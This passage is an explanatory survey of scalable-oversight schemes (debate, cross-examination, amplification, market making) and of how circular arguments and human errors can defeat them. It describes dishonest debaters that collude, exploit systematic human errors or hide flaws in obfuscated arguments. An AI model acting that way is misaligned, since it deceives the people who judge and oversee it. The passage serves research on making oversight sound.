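S is the amount of memory the procedure uses, l is the length of an oracle query, and K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in human answers. O(T log T) means at most some constant times T log T, and O(1) means a number that doesn't grow with T. The factor of log T comes from tracking the current position in the computation. When T is a million steps, log₂ T is about 20.

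The first version repeatedly halves the computation, as in the earlier simulation example. The judge has to read roughly log T midpoint states, which is slow if each one is large.

The contract example uses the second version. None of the example's three moves involves questioning a copy of a debater, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of cross-examination also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript, and this is the feature the protocol needs.

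During training, people answer the judge's queries. Once the model is in use, the debate runs without them, and users trust A's answer as long as B doesn't point out a flaw.

### What the second debater contributes

Without B, the judge wouldn't know where to look. Checking one random step of the contract transcript would find the false step one time in eight, and with a million steps it would almost never find it. Complexity theorists have ways to verify long computations with a single untrusted prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind these methods fail when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

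Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate than in the original model, because the honest debater only has to run the procedure and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. B still has to want to win, because if A and B cooperate, B can challenge a correct step and the judge will accept a false answer.

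Chen and colleagues instead use one prover and spot checks. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this cannot work for every procedure. If the final answer depends on every human judgement being right, the judge may have to check them all, because a single judgement can change the outcome, as in the contract example. Chen and colleagues therefore require the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. If that fraction is 1%, a prover would have to falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change the answer, and 300 random checks would catch this about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This is a simplification, since the judge also has to know that the prover asked the right questions.

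A question may depend on earlier answers, so Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels and let each one depend only on answers from lower levels. The level is another rank, but they found that it wasn't enough, because the prover in their first attempt could still choose between several versions of the lower-level answers. They fixed this by making the prover send checksums, short summaries computed from all the answers at each level, before the checking began. In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out the whole transcript before B picks a step, so A is already committed to one version.

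### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a clause is clear, so the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats each human answer as random. The judge might, for example, pick a person at random and ask them. The debaters then take the T steps in order:

1. A states p, the probability that the result of this step is yes, given the results so far.
2. A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3.
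3. If this number is at most p, the result is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. B can accept the step or stop the debate and challenge p.

If B challenges, the judge asks many people the question and compares p with the share who say yes. If B never challenges, the last result decides the debate.

In the earlier simulation example, randomness was dangerous because a dishonest debater could choose the noise. The random numbers prevent this. Because the copies cannot communicate, the total is random if even one of the numbers is random.

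Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose A predicts that three in four people would see such a flaw in a particular study, and B challenges the prediction. The judge then asks human raters, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see a flaw. The leaf is therefore a claim about what people would say, and the judge never determines whether the study is flawed.

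A's predictions are never exact, and many tiny errors can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires that small changes in the oracle's probabilities change the final answer's probability by a limited amount. Let O′ be any other oracle. For every question x, the procedure must satisfy:

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any query)

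Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose a procedure estimates the share of 1,000 people who would say yes. If each person's chance of saying yes changes by 0.1 percentage points, the average changes by at most 0.1 points. Another procedure might determine whether the number who say yes is odd. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, this procedure is right only about 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it hardly makes sense to ask such a question.

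The judge's number of queries grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. If K doesn't depend on T, the number of queries stays constant as T grows, but it can still be far too large to be practical. The protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and a challenge requires 192d² × log 100 human samples, which is about 20 million when K = 1. These constants make the proof work and are not recommendations.

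The theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the honest debater is only guaranteed to win 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times independently and taking the majority result would raise this to about 98%.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

The researchers also wrote the theorem for varying answers in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* and described the original paper as a baby step. In the code, the function that carries out the next step receives only the list of results so far, so it cannot use a later one.

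Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the proof covers the protocol's correctness and each player's running time, measured only in oracle queries, but not memory use. The formal version uses an outside source of randomness in place of the numbers from the copies, so the computer has not checked that part of the protocol. It applies the Lipschitz condition to one question at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The proof doesn't cover whether human judgements are right or whether training produces honest debaters.

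### If the debaters disagree about the procedure

All these theorems define the correct answer as whatever M outputs when O answers its queries. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the safety of relying on this answer as a separate assumption. M specifies when to consult people and whether to hear counterarguments, so a debate about whether M was followed cannot correct those choices.

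Suppose A wants to use a different rule, under which the company signs the contract if people find the payment clause clear. If clause 1 is the payment clause, the company would sign under this rule but not under the rule of three clear clauses. A and B could each write a perfect transcript for their preferred rule. The judge would learn what each rule implies, but not which one the company should use.

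They could hold another debate about which rule to use, but that debate would also need an agreed procedure, which the debaters could dispute in turn. This would continue without end unless people eventually adopted some procedure without a debate. The argument for a rule can also be circular. A might recommend the payment rule because it approves sound contracts like this one, and then argue that the contract is sound because the rule approves it. Every step in A's transcript would still be correct, because the transcript doesn't include the argument about which procedure to use.

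In one version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater proposes the plan. The researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, and A supplies a plan and a justification for each step. The agreed procedure is to check that every part is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. The judge's bounds stay the same, but the honest debater's time doesn't include finding the plan.

In this version, "yes" is correct if any plan passes the check and answers yes. If one acceptable plan concludes that caffeine helps and another that it doesn't, a debater arguing for either conclusion can win by choosing the plan that supports it. The opponent can challenge a step in that plan but cannot propose a different plan in response. To prevent this, the people who write the checking procedure would need to include a step that compares the plan with its alternatives.

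A procedure can also be circular. Suppose it takes the earlier example of the witness and the documents, rates each by how well it agrees with the other, and repeats this ten times. Each rating gets a new step number, so the transcript has no circle, and the debate can confirm that A calculated every rating correctly. But if both ratings start at an arbitrary 90% and the procedure never consults other evidence, all the later ratings depend on that arbitrary number.

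Agreeing on a procedure may also be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) explains that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each takes a million steps to spell out in a form that people can judge. A full transcript would have a billion steps. Debating the short version first and spelling out only the disputed step can fail, because the honest debater may know that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which.

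### When a human judgement assumes the conclusion

A person asked whether clause 3 is clear might reason that the company's lawyers would never offer a bad contract, so the clause must be fine. That judgement assumes the conclusion the procedure is meant to reach. A claim graph that included the person's reasons would have an arrow from step 3 to step 8. The transcript doesn't show this arrow because the model treats the person as a black box.

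B may know exactly what went wrong and still be unable to win. If B challenges step 3, the judge asks a person, who says the clause is clear, so A's step is correct under the rules. The theorem still guarantees that the debate gives the same answer as running the whole procedure with people answering every query, but those people would have made the same mistake.

Leaving context out of the query can help. If people see only the text of clause 3, without the company's name or the purpose of the check, they have less chance to reason from the conclusion. In the caffeine review, raters could judge a study's methods without seeing its results, since someone who already believes caffeine is beneficial might look for flaws in a study that found no benefit. But missing context can also make a question harder to answer, because people may need to read definitions elsewhere in the contract to tell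 whether a clause is clear.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate. Irving's "Dodging systematic human errors" proposes letting B overrule some of the human answers. B chooses a rule for identifying suspect questions and can replace the answers to them, but the rule may cover only a small fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when its argument would still hold with that fraction of the answers wrong.

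In the contract example, suppose the four questions count equally and ε is one quarter, so B can change one answer. If people find all four clauses clear, B can only reduce the count to three, and the contract still passes. If they find exactly three clear, B can reduce the count to two and win, even if all the human answers were right. B can now defeat a judgement that assumes the conclusion, but it can also defeat some correct answers.

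It is also unclear how to choose ε. A commenter pointed out that many of the questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with. One reply suggested raising ε until the system can no longer do useful work and then lowering it a little, but this bases the value on what the task can tolerate, not on what is safe.

Irving also warns that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but most of the questions that trained debaters send to the judge could fall within that 1%. For example, if people tend to approve any clause in a contract they already trust, a dishonest debater can learn to make its arguments depend on such clauses.

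## Can branches that share a subclaim end up supporting each other?

The circular arguments described so far run along a single path, where an opponent can in principle point to the repeated claim. But large arguments often use a claim more than once, and when one branch relies on another's results, the two can form a circle that no single path contains.

Two branches can rest on the same subclaim without making the argument circular. Suppose a debater argues that a water plant can restart because its pump is running and its alarm is working, and both claims rest on a third, that the power is on. In the claim graph, two arrows lead to "the power is on", which the judge can check. The argument isn't circular because no arrow leads from there back to the pump or the alarm.

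### A million copies of one leaf

In an argument tree, the copies of a shared claim can multiply quickly. One example is the claim that a sheet of paper folded in half 20 times has 1,048,576 layers. The folded stack consists of two stacks, each folded 19 times, so the claim uses the result for 19 folds twice. That result uses the result for 18 folds twice, and so on down to the unfolded sheet, which has one layer.

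The claim graph has 21 claims, one for each number of folds from 0 to 20. The argument tree has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves, all of them the claim that an unfolded sheet has one layer.

A debate that follows one path takes 20 steps with or without reuse. Reuse matters more for methods that answer every subquestion. Without it, HCH would ask more than a million humans the same question about the unfolded sheet. One person giving one answer a second would need about 12 days, compared with 21 seconds to address each of the 21 distinct claims once. Debates also benefit from reuse when several lines of argument run in parallel, or when a later debate can build on an earlier one.

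### Two branches that each stop early

Reuse becomes dangerous when a branch treats a claim as settled before anyone has settled it. Suppose that a sound pump in the plant delivers water at a pressure of 4 bar, and the gauge shows 4 bar. A debater argues that the plant can restart because of two claims:

- P: the pump is sound.
- Q: the gauge is accurate.

In branch 1, the debater supports P (the pump is sound) by arguing that the gauge shows 4 bar and is accurate. The branch stops at Q (the gauge is accurate), with a note that branch 2 has established it. In branch 2, the debater supports Q by arguing that the gauge shows 4 bar, which is what a sound pump delivers. This branch stops at P, with a note that branch 1 has established it.

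```
Branch 1:  restart ──► P ──► Q   (stop: see branch 2)
Branch 2:  restart ──► Q ──► P   (stop: see branch 1)
```

No claim appears twice on either path, and both steps are valid. The judge can read the gauge and confirm that it shows 4 bar. But the pump is worn and delivers only 2 bar, and the gauge reads 2 bar too high, so P and Q are both false. The argument for each relies on the other.

The OpenAI rules follow one dispute at a time, so unless debaters can reuse earlier results, a circular argument would have to defend P with Q and then Q with P on the same path. Separate branches can end up supporting each other if a protocol explores them in parallel, gives them to different judges, or lets debaters cite results from elsewhere.

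### What the judge has to write down

To find this circle, the judge needs a record that covers all the branches, with one entry for each distinct claim:

| Claim | Rests on | Reason the branch stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The plant can restart | P and Q | – |
| P: the pump is sound | The reading and Q | Branch 2 established Q |
| Q: the gauge is accurate | The reading and P | Branch 1 established P |
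| The gauge shows 4 bar | Nothing | The judge read the gauge |

The judge crosses out the leaves, then any claim whose supports are all crossed out, and repeats this until no more claims can be crossed out. Here the judge crosses out the reading and then gets stuck, because P can't be crossed out before Q, or Q before P. The claim about restarting the plant can't be crossed out until both are.

A computer can check the record for circles without understanding pumps or gauges, provided someone has identified which wordings express the same claim. The record must also include claims that a branch only cited. If it listed "branch 2 established Q" as a leaf, with no link to the argument for Q, the computer would miss the circle.

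### Four rules, tried on the pump and the gauge

A protocol could try to block the circle in several ways:

| Rule | Effect on the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Branches may not reuse results | Branch 1 must argue for Q and comes back to P, so the repeat shows on its path | Debaters argue for shared claims again at every use |
| Each branch carries a list of its ancestors | Neither branch finds a repeat, so the circle gets through | Every step carries more text |
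| Branches may cite only closed claims | Neither P nor Q can close | Branches have to wait for each other |
| Each claim has one rank across the whole graph | P must rank above Q and Q above P, which is impossible | Someone has to rank every claim consistently |

A claim's ancestors are the claims above it on the current path. When branch 1 reaches Q, its list of ancestors contains the restart claim and P but not Q, so the citation looks acceptable. When branch 2 reaches P, its list contains the restart claim and Q but not P, so that citation looks acceptable too. Neither list reveals the circle, because each records only how the debate reached a claim, and the circle depends on what supports that claim in the other branch.

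The list does help when a circle lies on one path. Shah gave an example from HCH in which a human is asked "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a second human for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third answers 150. The third human could have noticed the repeat if they had seen the earlier questions.

The judge could also compare branch 1's list of ancestors with everything that Q rests on. This would expose the circle only if branch 2 had already cited P. Otherwise, the judge would have to repeat the comparison later.

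The rule about closed claims avoids this timing problem. A claim closes once the judge has accepted the step that supports it and everything it rests on is either a leaf or already closed. Each claim therefore closes after its supports, so the order of closing acts as a rank and rules out circular arguments. In the paper-folding example, the result for 0 folds closes first and the result for 20 folds closes last, after 21 checks.

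If a debate settled a claim by following only one path of subclaims beneath it, the claim may still be false. Other arguments can then rely on the false claim, and if the judge later withdraws it, every claim that depends on it needs to be rechecked.

Ranking claims across the whole graph lets branches run in parallel, because the judge can check each citation by comparing two ranks. But a fixed ranking can exclude sound arguments. One engineer might test the gauge against a reference instrument and then use it to check the pump, while another might take the pump apart to inspect it and then use it to check the gauge. A fixed ranking allows only one of these orders, while the rule about closed claims allows whichever the engineer completes.

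### Claims that both debaters accept

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim both debaters accept counts as true. Cross-examination can establish a pool of such claims before the main debate. The judge can then concentrate on catching lies about the claims still in dispute instead of weighing two large arguments.

If one debater is honest and knows all the relevant facts, a circle among the accepted claims does no harm. That debater knows the pump is worn, and so would accept neither P nor Q. Because the debater accepts only true claims, every claim in the pool is true, whatever arguments connect it to the others.

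Barnes and colleagues say the assumption of honesty may be false. They argue that optimal play will still be honest if a judge who makes this assumption prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The judge's decisions when both debaters lie don't change which strategy is best. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, when both debaters may be lying. A judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a model little incentive to become slightly more honest.

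The rule also works only if the honest debater knows enough. Suppose the debater has never seen the pump or tested the gauge. In branch 1, the debater accepts Q after hearing that the gauge shows what a sound pump would deliver. In branch 2, the debater accepts P after hearing that an accurate gauge shows the right pressure. The debater is sincere both times but adds two false claims to the pool. The judge then treats P and Q as leaves, and neither branch goes any further.

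An obfuscated argument can have the same effect, because the honest debater may have no specific claim to dispute. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the debaters are copies of one model, since they may make the same mistake.

A protocol could reduce the danger by labelling these claims "accepted" instead of "checked" and recording why each debater accepted them. A debater might also accept Q only for the sake of argument, to save time for a more important dispute. That acceptance should apply only within its own branch, because otherwise a debater could cite it as proof in branch 2.

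### An exact test from logic programming

A logic program is a list of facts and of rules such as "P if Q". *The Well-Founded Semantics for General Logic Programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) sets out a method for deciding which claims in such a program are true. Claims that have no support except one another form an "unfounded set", and the method treats them as false.

Anger, Gebser and Schaub, in *Approaching the Core of Unfounded Sets*, use a definition close to the original. A set U of claims is unfounded, given what we already know to be true or false, if at least one of these conditions holds for every rule in the program:

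- The rule's conclusion is not in U.
- The rule cannot apply, because its conditions are false.
- The rule requires some claim in U to be true.

In other words, every available argument for a member of U either fails or relies on a member of U. In the plant example, the set containing P and Q meets this condition because the only rule for each claim requires the other, so both count as false.

Now suppose someone has tested the gauge against a reference instrument. Call the claim that the two matched R, and leave out the reading of 4 bar, which nobody disputes. The effect of R depends on how the rules use it. Anger and colleagues show this with two small programs, which look like this for the plant:

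| Program | Rules | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R is a fact. Q if both R and P. P if Q. | R |
| 2 | R is a fact. Q if R. Q if P. P if Q. | R, Q and P |

Both programs have the same claim graph, with arrows from Q to R, from Q to P and from P to Q. In program 1, the reference test can't establish Q without a sound pump, so P and Q each still need the other to be established first. In program 2, the test alone establishes Q, and Q then establishes P. The circle is still there, but it does no harm because Q has support from outside it.

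A claim graph with plain arrows therefore doesn't show whether a circle is harmful. The record also has to show which supporting claims an argument needs together and which are alternatives.

### A reason that comes earlier

Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* reviews several equivalent definitions of stable models, the acceptable sets of true claims in a logic program. Under one definition, a set of claims is a stable model if it satisfies every rule and has no non-empty unfounded subset. Under another, the set must satisfy every rule, and its claims must have an order in which each claim follows from a rule that relies only on earlier ones. When there are finitely many claims, this order can be expressed by giving each claim a whole-number rank.

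Lifschitz illustrates the difference between having a reason and having an earlier reason with a program of one fact and one rule. The fact can be read as "Ann is Bo's neighbour" and the rule as "if X is Y's neighbour, then Y is X's neighbour". Together they imply that Bo is Ann's neighbour. The rule derives each claim about Ann and Bo from the other, so the two claims form a circle, but the first is already given as a fact, which supports the circle from outside.

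Someone could add the claim that Bo is his own neighbour and give that same claim as its reason. This also fits the rule, and the reason is a true claim. But no order can put the claim before itself, so it isn't in the stable model.

This suggests a more permissive rule for debates: the judge could require each claim to have at least one complete argument that uses only lower-ranked claims, rather than requiring every arrow to lead to a lower rank. Both engineers' arguments could then stay in the record, as long as one of them supports the claims about the pump and the gauge with something outside the circle.

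### When a claim loses its outside support

A harmless circle can become harmful if the judge withdraws a claim. Suppose the reference test established Q, and Q established P. Later, a debater adds that P also supports Q. If the reference instrument turns out to be faulty, a judge who checks only whether any argument still supports Q will find the one from P and keep both claims.

Anger and colleagues describe how smodels, a program that solves logic problems, deals with such changes. For each claim that it hasn't ruled out, smodels keeps a "source pointer" to a rule that gives the claim outside support. When something changes, it does the following:

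1. It removes pointers to rules that can no longer apply. Q loses its pointer to the reference test.
2. It removes pointers to rules that rely on a claim without a pointer. P relies on Q, so P loses its pointer too.
3. It looks for new rules whose supporting claims all have pointers. The rule "Q if P" doesn't qualify, because P has no pointer, and "P if Q" fails for the same reason.
4. It marks the claims still without pointers as false. These are P and Q.

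In a debate, "unsupported" would be a better label than "false". A logic program treats its rules as complete, so a claim that no rule supports is false by convention. But a debate's judge has heard only the arguments the debaters chose to give, and the pump might be sound for a reason nobody mentioned.

Some circular arguments rest on denials. One debater might say that the pump is faulty because the gauge isn't, while the other says that the gauge is faulty because the pump isn't. The well-founded semantics assigns a third value, "unknown", to two claims that each hold exactly when the other does not. A judge should likewise not choose between the pump and the gauge until someone tests one of them.

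### Circular reasoning that works over time

Engineers sometimes deliberately use arguments that look circular. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they check a system too large to analyse as a whole by showing that component A works if component B does, and that B works if A does. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that assumptions that depend on each other are a known source of unsound proofs.

Suppose two machines each display a digit, and each instantly copies the other's display. As in the 8 − 5 circle, the copying doesn't prove that either machine shows 0, because both could show 1.

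If each machine instead copies what the other showed one second earlier, and both start at 0, the argument works. Write A(t) for "A shows 0 at second t" and B(t) for the same claim about B. For every t after the start:

- A(t) follows from B(t − 1).
- B(t) follows from A(t − 1).

Both machines start at 0 and copy correctly after that, so neither ever shows another digit. The first wrong digit would have to come from an earlier error, and there is none. The same is true of the first wrong result in a transcript.

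The time t acts as a rank. A graph whose only claims are "A works" and "B works" has a circle, but attaching times to the claims turns it into chains that end at second 0. McMillan explains in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* that induction over time resolves the apparent circularity. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) used a theorem prover to verify that one of McMillan's rules is sound.

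*The circular compositional proof*, a tutorial page, applies this to a processor in which one instruction waits for the result of another. Proving that inputs eventually arrive requires assuming that results eventually appear, but results can't appear without inputs. The tutorial breaks the circle by letting the claim about inputs at time t assume only that results were on track up to time t − 1.

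A claim that something will eventually happen is harder to handle than a claim that nothing ever goes wrong, because there may be no moment at which it fails. We can identify the second when a machine shows the wrong digit, but a result that hasn't arrived could always still be on its way. McMillan presents a rule for circular proofs that covers both kinds of claim, and says earlier methods covered only claims that nothing goes wrong. In a debate, a claim such as "the company will eventually fix the fault" raises the same difficulty unless it comes with a deadline.

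Putting times into the claims can also break circular assumptions, so the components don't need to be ranked in a fixed order. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses this approach to check computer networks.

But adding dates wouldn't fix the argument about the pump and the gauge. The gauge's accuracy on Monday doesn't prove that the pump is sound on Tuesday, since either could break overnight. Even if each step held from one day to the next, someone would still have to check the equipment on the first day. Claims about whether a contract is fair may have no useful order in time.

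*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning that some true claims about a system can't be proved with them. It gives a new circular rule that is sound and complete, and shows that proofs that use its circular rules can be efficiently converted into non-circular ones. So if a judge bans circular arguments, the honest debater may still be able to use these proofs, but would have to rewrite them in non-circular form.

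### When two claims properly strengthen each other

A strict ban on circular arguments seems to conflict with ordinary good reasoning. If two strangers separately describe the same car leaving a robbery, each account makes the other more believable. An investigator who refused to let either account support the other would ignore useful evidence.

The pump and the gauge can strengthen each other in the same way if there is independent evidence for both. Suppose service records make it 80% likely that the pump is sound, and separate test records make it 80% likely that the gauge is accurate. An accurate gauge shows 4 bar if the pump is sound and never does if the pump is worn. A faulty gauge shows 4 bar one time in ten, whatever the pump does. The gauge shows 4 bar:

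| Pump | Gauge | Chance before the reading | Chance of showing 4 bar | Product |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | Accurate | 0.64 | 1 | 0.640 |
| Sound | Faulty | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Worn | Accurate | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn | Faulty | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.66. Cases where the pump is sound account for 0.656 of this, so the chance that it is sound rises to about 99%. The chance that the gauge is accurate rises to about 97% (0.64 ÷ 0.66). Each claim has made the other more likely without any mistake in the reasoning.

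It would be a mistake for the judge to start from these higher figures and count the same 4 bar reading again as fresh evidence. Confidence in the gauge would rise to 99.7% and confidence in the pump to more than 99.99%, although nobody had looked at the plant again.

The calculation also assumes that the debater didn't choose the example because of its reading. A dishonest debater with many faulty gauges could pick one that happens to show 4 bar, and the agreement would then be much weaker evidence.

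An honest debater can present this kind of support without arguing in a circle. The debater makes a single claim about how likely each combination of pump and gauge states is, instead of using P to support Q and Q to support P. That claim rests on the service records, the test records and the reading, and the judge counts each of them once. This is manageable for two claims, which have four combinations, but twenty claims that all bear on one another would have more than a million.

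## Can a model trained on its own answers settle on a circular one?

Iterated amplification lacks the opponent who, in a debate, gains by exposing a circular argument. It trains a model to imitate a person who puts subquestions to the model itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the answers a person gives with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) changes M, which changes Amp(M), and the cycle repeats.

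*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy also has 100 helpers, you have 10,100 in total, and a third level adds a million more. Nobody could employ that many people, so in iterated amplification the model does the work of everyone below the person at the top.

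HCH is this tree of people with no limit on the number of calls. The name is short for "humans consulting HCH", because each person in the tree can consult another copy of the tree. The definition doesn't require a subquestion to be easier than the question above it.

### Three people and a wrong sum

Real systems need a limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes one way to set it, in which each person has a finite budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquestion may use. Every call uses some of the budget, so the process has to end.

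Shah's 100 + 100 example, from the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, shows why ending is not enough. The first person has a budget of 3:

| Person | Budget | Question | What the person does | Answer |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 3 | What is 100 + 100? | Asks person 2 for 2 × 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | What is 2 × 100? | Asks person 3 for 100 + 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 1 | What is 100 + 100? | Guesses | 150 |

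The budget falls at every step, and the first two people reason correctly, because 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 really are equal. But the answer they pass back up is person 3's guess. The budget is a countdown like the declared ranks in the 8 − 5 example: it belongs to the call, so the same question can come up once with a budget of 3 and again with a budget of 1. (As before, the short sums stand in for calculations too long for one person.)

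Shah noted that increasing the budget doesn't change the answer as long as people keep breaking the question down in the same way. With a budget of 1,001, a thousand people pass the question on, and the last person still has to guess what 100 + 100 is. A budget of 4 would be enough if person 1 instead asked three people to add one column of digits each, because anyone can work out 0 + 0 and 1 + 1.

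Person 3 could also have admitted to not knowing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, included a "?" answer in their experiments for cases where the subanswers were inconsistent or didn't settle the question. If person 3 had replied "?", the others could have passed that up, and person 1 would have known that the question was still open. Person 1 can't tell that from a guess. Ought points out that one wrong reply low in the tree can spoil the final answer if the people who use that reply aren't careful enough.

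### Many answers that agree with themselves

During training, the model replaces the people below the top and answers their questions from what it has learned. We can picture the model as a table with one answer for each question. In each round, a person rewrites every answer using the other answers in the table. Training has settled when the table reaches a fixed point, where rewriting changes nothing and M and Amp(M) give the same answers.

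If every question has a rank, and people always give the same answer when they receive the same subanswers, there is only one fixed point. People answer rank 0 questions without help, so those answers are the same in every fixed point. Answers at rank 1 depend only on answers at rank 0, so they are also the same, and the same reasoning applies to each higher rank.

Suppose people always answer "What is 100 + 100?" with the model's answer to "What is 2 × 100?", and the other way round. If the model answers 200 to both, rewriting changes nothing. The same is true if it answers 150 or 7 to both. Every number gives a fixed point where the model fits its training data perfectly, so the engineers would see no error.

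Which number results depends on where the model starts and how the engineers train it. Suppose it begins with 150 for 100 + 100 and 180 for 2 × 100:

| How training changes the answers | 100 + 100 | 2 × 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replaces the answer to 100 + 100 first | 180 | 180 |
| Replaces the answer to 2 × 100 first | 150 | 150 |
| Moves both halfway towards each other at once | 165 | 165 |
| Replaces both at once | Swaps for ever | Swaps for ever |

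The correct answer is not in the table. Hubinger acknowledged this problem in the thread, writing that without a requirement for smaller subproblems, HCH can have several fixed points, and that whatever mechanism selects among them could have a lot of power over the result.

A model that learned arithmetic from textbooks would start with 200 for both questions and keep it. So a circle preserves whatever the model believed beforehand. This is harmless for 100 + 100, but when people can't check the answer, the model's prior belief is what they wanted to test.

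Two questions can also refer to each other in a way that allows no fixed point. Let question A be "Is the answer to B yes?" and question B be "Is the answer to A no?" If the answer to A is yes, the answer to B must be yes, but that means the answer to A is no. Answering no to A also leads to a contradiction. A model trained on such a pair would keep changing its answers.

### Using a prediction as a reason

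Market making can have the same problem. The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose instead that the shares pay out according to a person's final opinion on a question, and that a trader can change that opinion with arguments. The trader can make money from any argument that would move the opinion away from the current price. Once no such argument is left, the price should match what the person would think after hearing all the arguments. In Hubinger's scheme, the predictor sets the price, and the model that writes the arguments, called the adversary, acts as the trader.

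Shah objected that the original scheme was weaker than debate. To check the sum of a list of numbers, a person who can add only two at a time would need to hear an argument as long as the list, whereas debaters can keep halving the part in dispute. Hubinger solved this by letting the adversary cite the predictor's answers to other questions. This makes arguments short enough for a person to follow, but also lets two predictions support each other.

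In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger uses such citations to argue that market making can answer every decidable question, meaning every yes-or-no question that some program always answers correctly in a finite time. The person considers a program paused partway through its work and listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The next step ends the program with this answer.
- The next step takes the program to this new state, and the predictor expects this answer from there.

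Hubinger then reasons by induction on the number of steps left. If one step is left, the person can check it, so the adversary can exploit any wrong prediction. If more steps are left, he assumes the predictor is right about every state closer to the end. The person can check the next step, and the prediction for the new state is correct, so any argument the person accepts leads to the right answer. A predictor that the adversary cannot exploit must therefore be right about every state, including the first.

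The program's memory may be too large for anyone to read, so the proof uses pointers to text. The same post gives a similar proof for amplification with pointers. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that amplification without pointers still reaches EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

The number of steps left is a rank. The person doesn't need to know this number, but does need to know that the program will stop. If a program alternates between two states forever and the predictor expects "yes" from both, each prediction supports the other, and the adversary has no argument that the person will accept. The same is true if the predictor expects "no" from both. The proof avoids circular support by assuming that the program halts, so it offers no protection on questions where people can't establish that the subquestions run out.

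It also assumes that the person ignores every other kind of argument. Someone asking whether a plan is safe would first have to express the question as a program and then ignore any argument that doesn't fit the two forms above, however persuasive.

### A wrong prediction can overturn a right one

Shah's first objection to the citations was that people would be trusting answers they couldn't verify. Suppose the predictor is right that 100 + 100 is 200 but wrongly gives 150 for 2 × 100. The adversary can earn a reward by citing the second prediction to change the person's answer from 200 to 150, and training then pushes the predictor towards the wrong answer. Shah thought this could break training, because the adversary would have an incentive to search for the predictor's mistakes and use them as evidence.

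Another participant pointed out that the induction relies on the predictor being right about every smaller case, but a real predictor is right only some of the time. A longer chain of predictions is more likely to contain a mistake, and if it does, the correct answer may not earn the best score.

This could happen quickly. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on questions that people can answer alone. Each question one level up needs two correct answers from the level below, and imitating the person adds another 1% chance of error. Accuracy is then about 97% on the second level (0.99³) and 73% on the fifth (0.99³¹). By the tenth level, the model is almost never right. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the answer. Still, the final answer can be unreliable even when subquestions get smaller at every step and the argument contains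 no circle.

The thread offers two reasons for hope. First, Demski suggested that correct answers would spread from simple cases to harder ones. He thought this especially likely if people know that a partly trained model is more reliable on simple questions, but it works only where they can tell which case is simpler.

Shah himself gave the other reason, which is that most claims can be supported in a huge number of ways. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all led to the same wrong answer, so some other argument might break the circle. He wasn't sure and said he would be interested in experiments, and Hubinger agreed.

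The 100 + 100 circle shows when this would work. Suppose that one time in ten, the person asked for 100 + 100 ignores the model and adds the numbers. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct once training settles. If the model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data, then:

p = 0.1 + 0.9p

The only solution is p = 1, so even occasional independent answers would eventually remove the error. But if the model always gives the most common answer in its training data, and it starts by answering 150, nine in ten examples will continue to have 150 as the answer and the model will never change. Removing the error also requires that an independent argument exist. If every argument people can think of relies on the same circular reasoning, trying more of them won't help.

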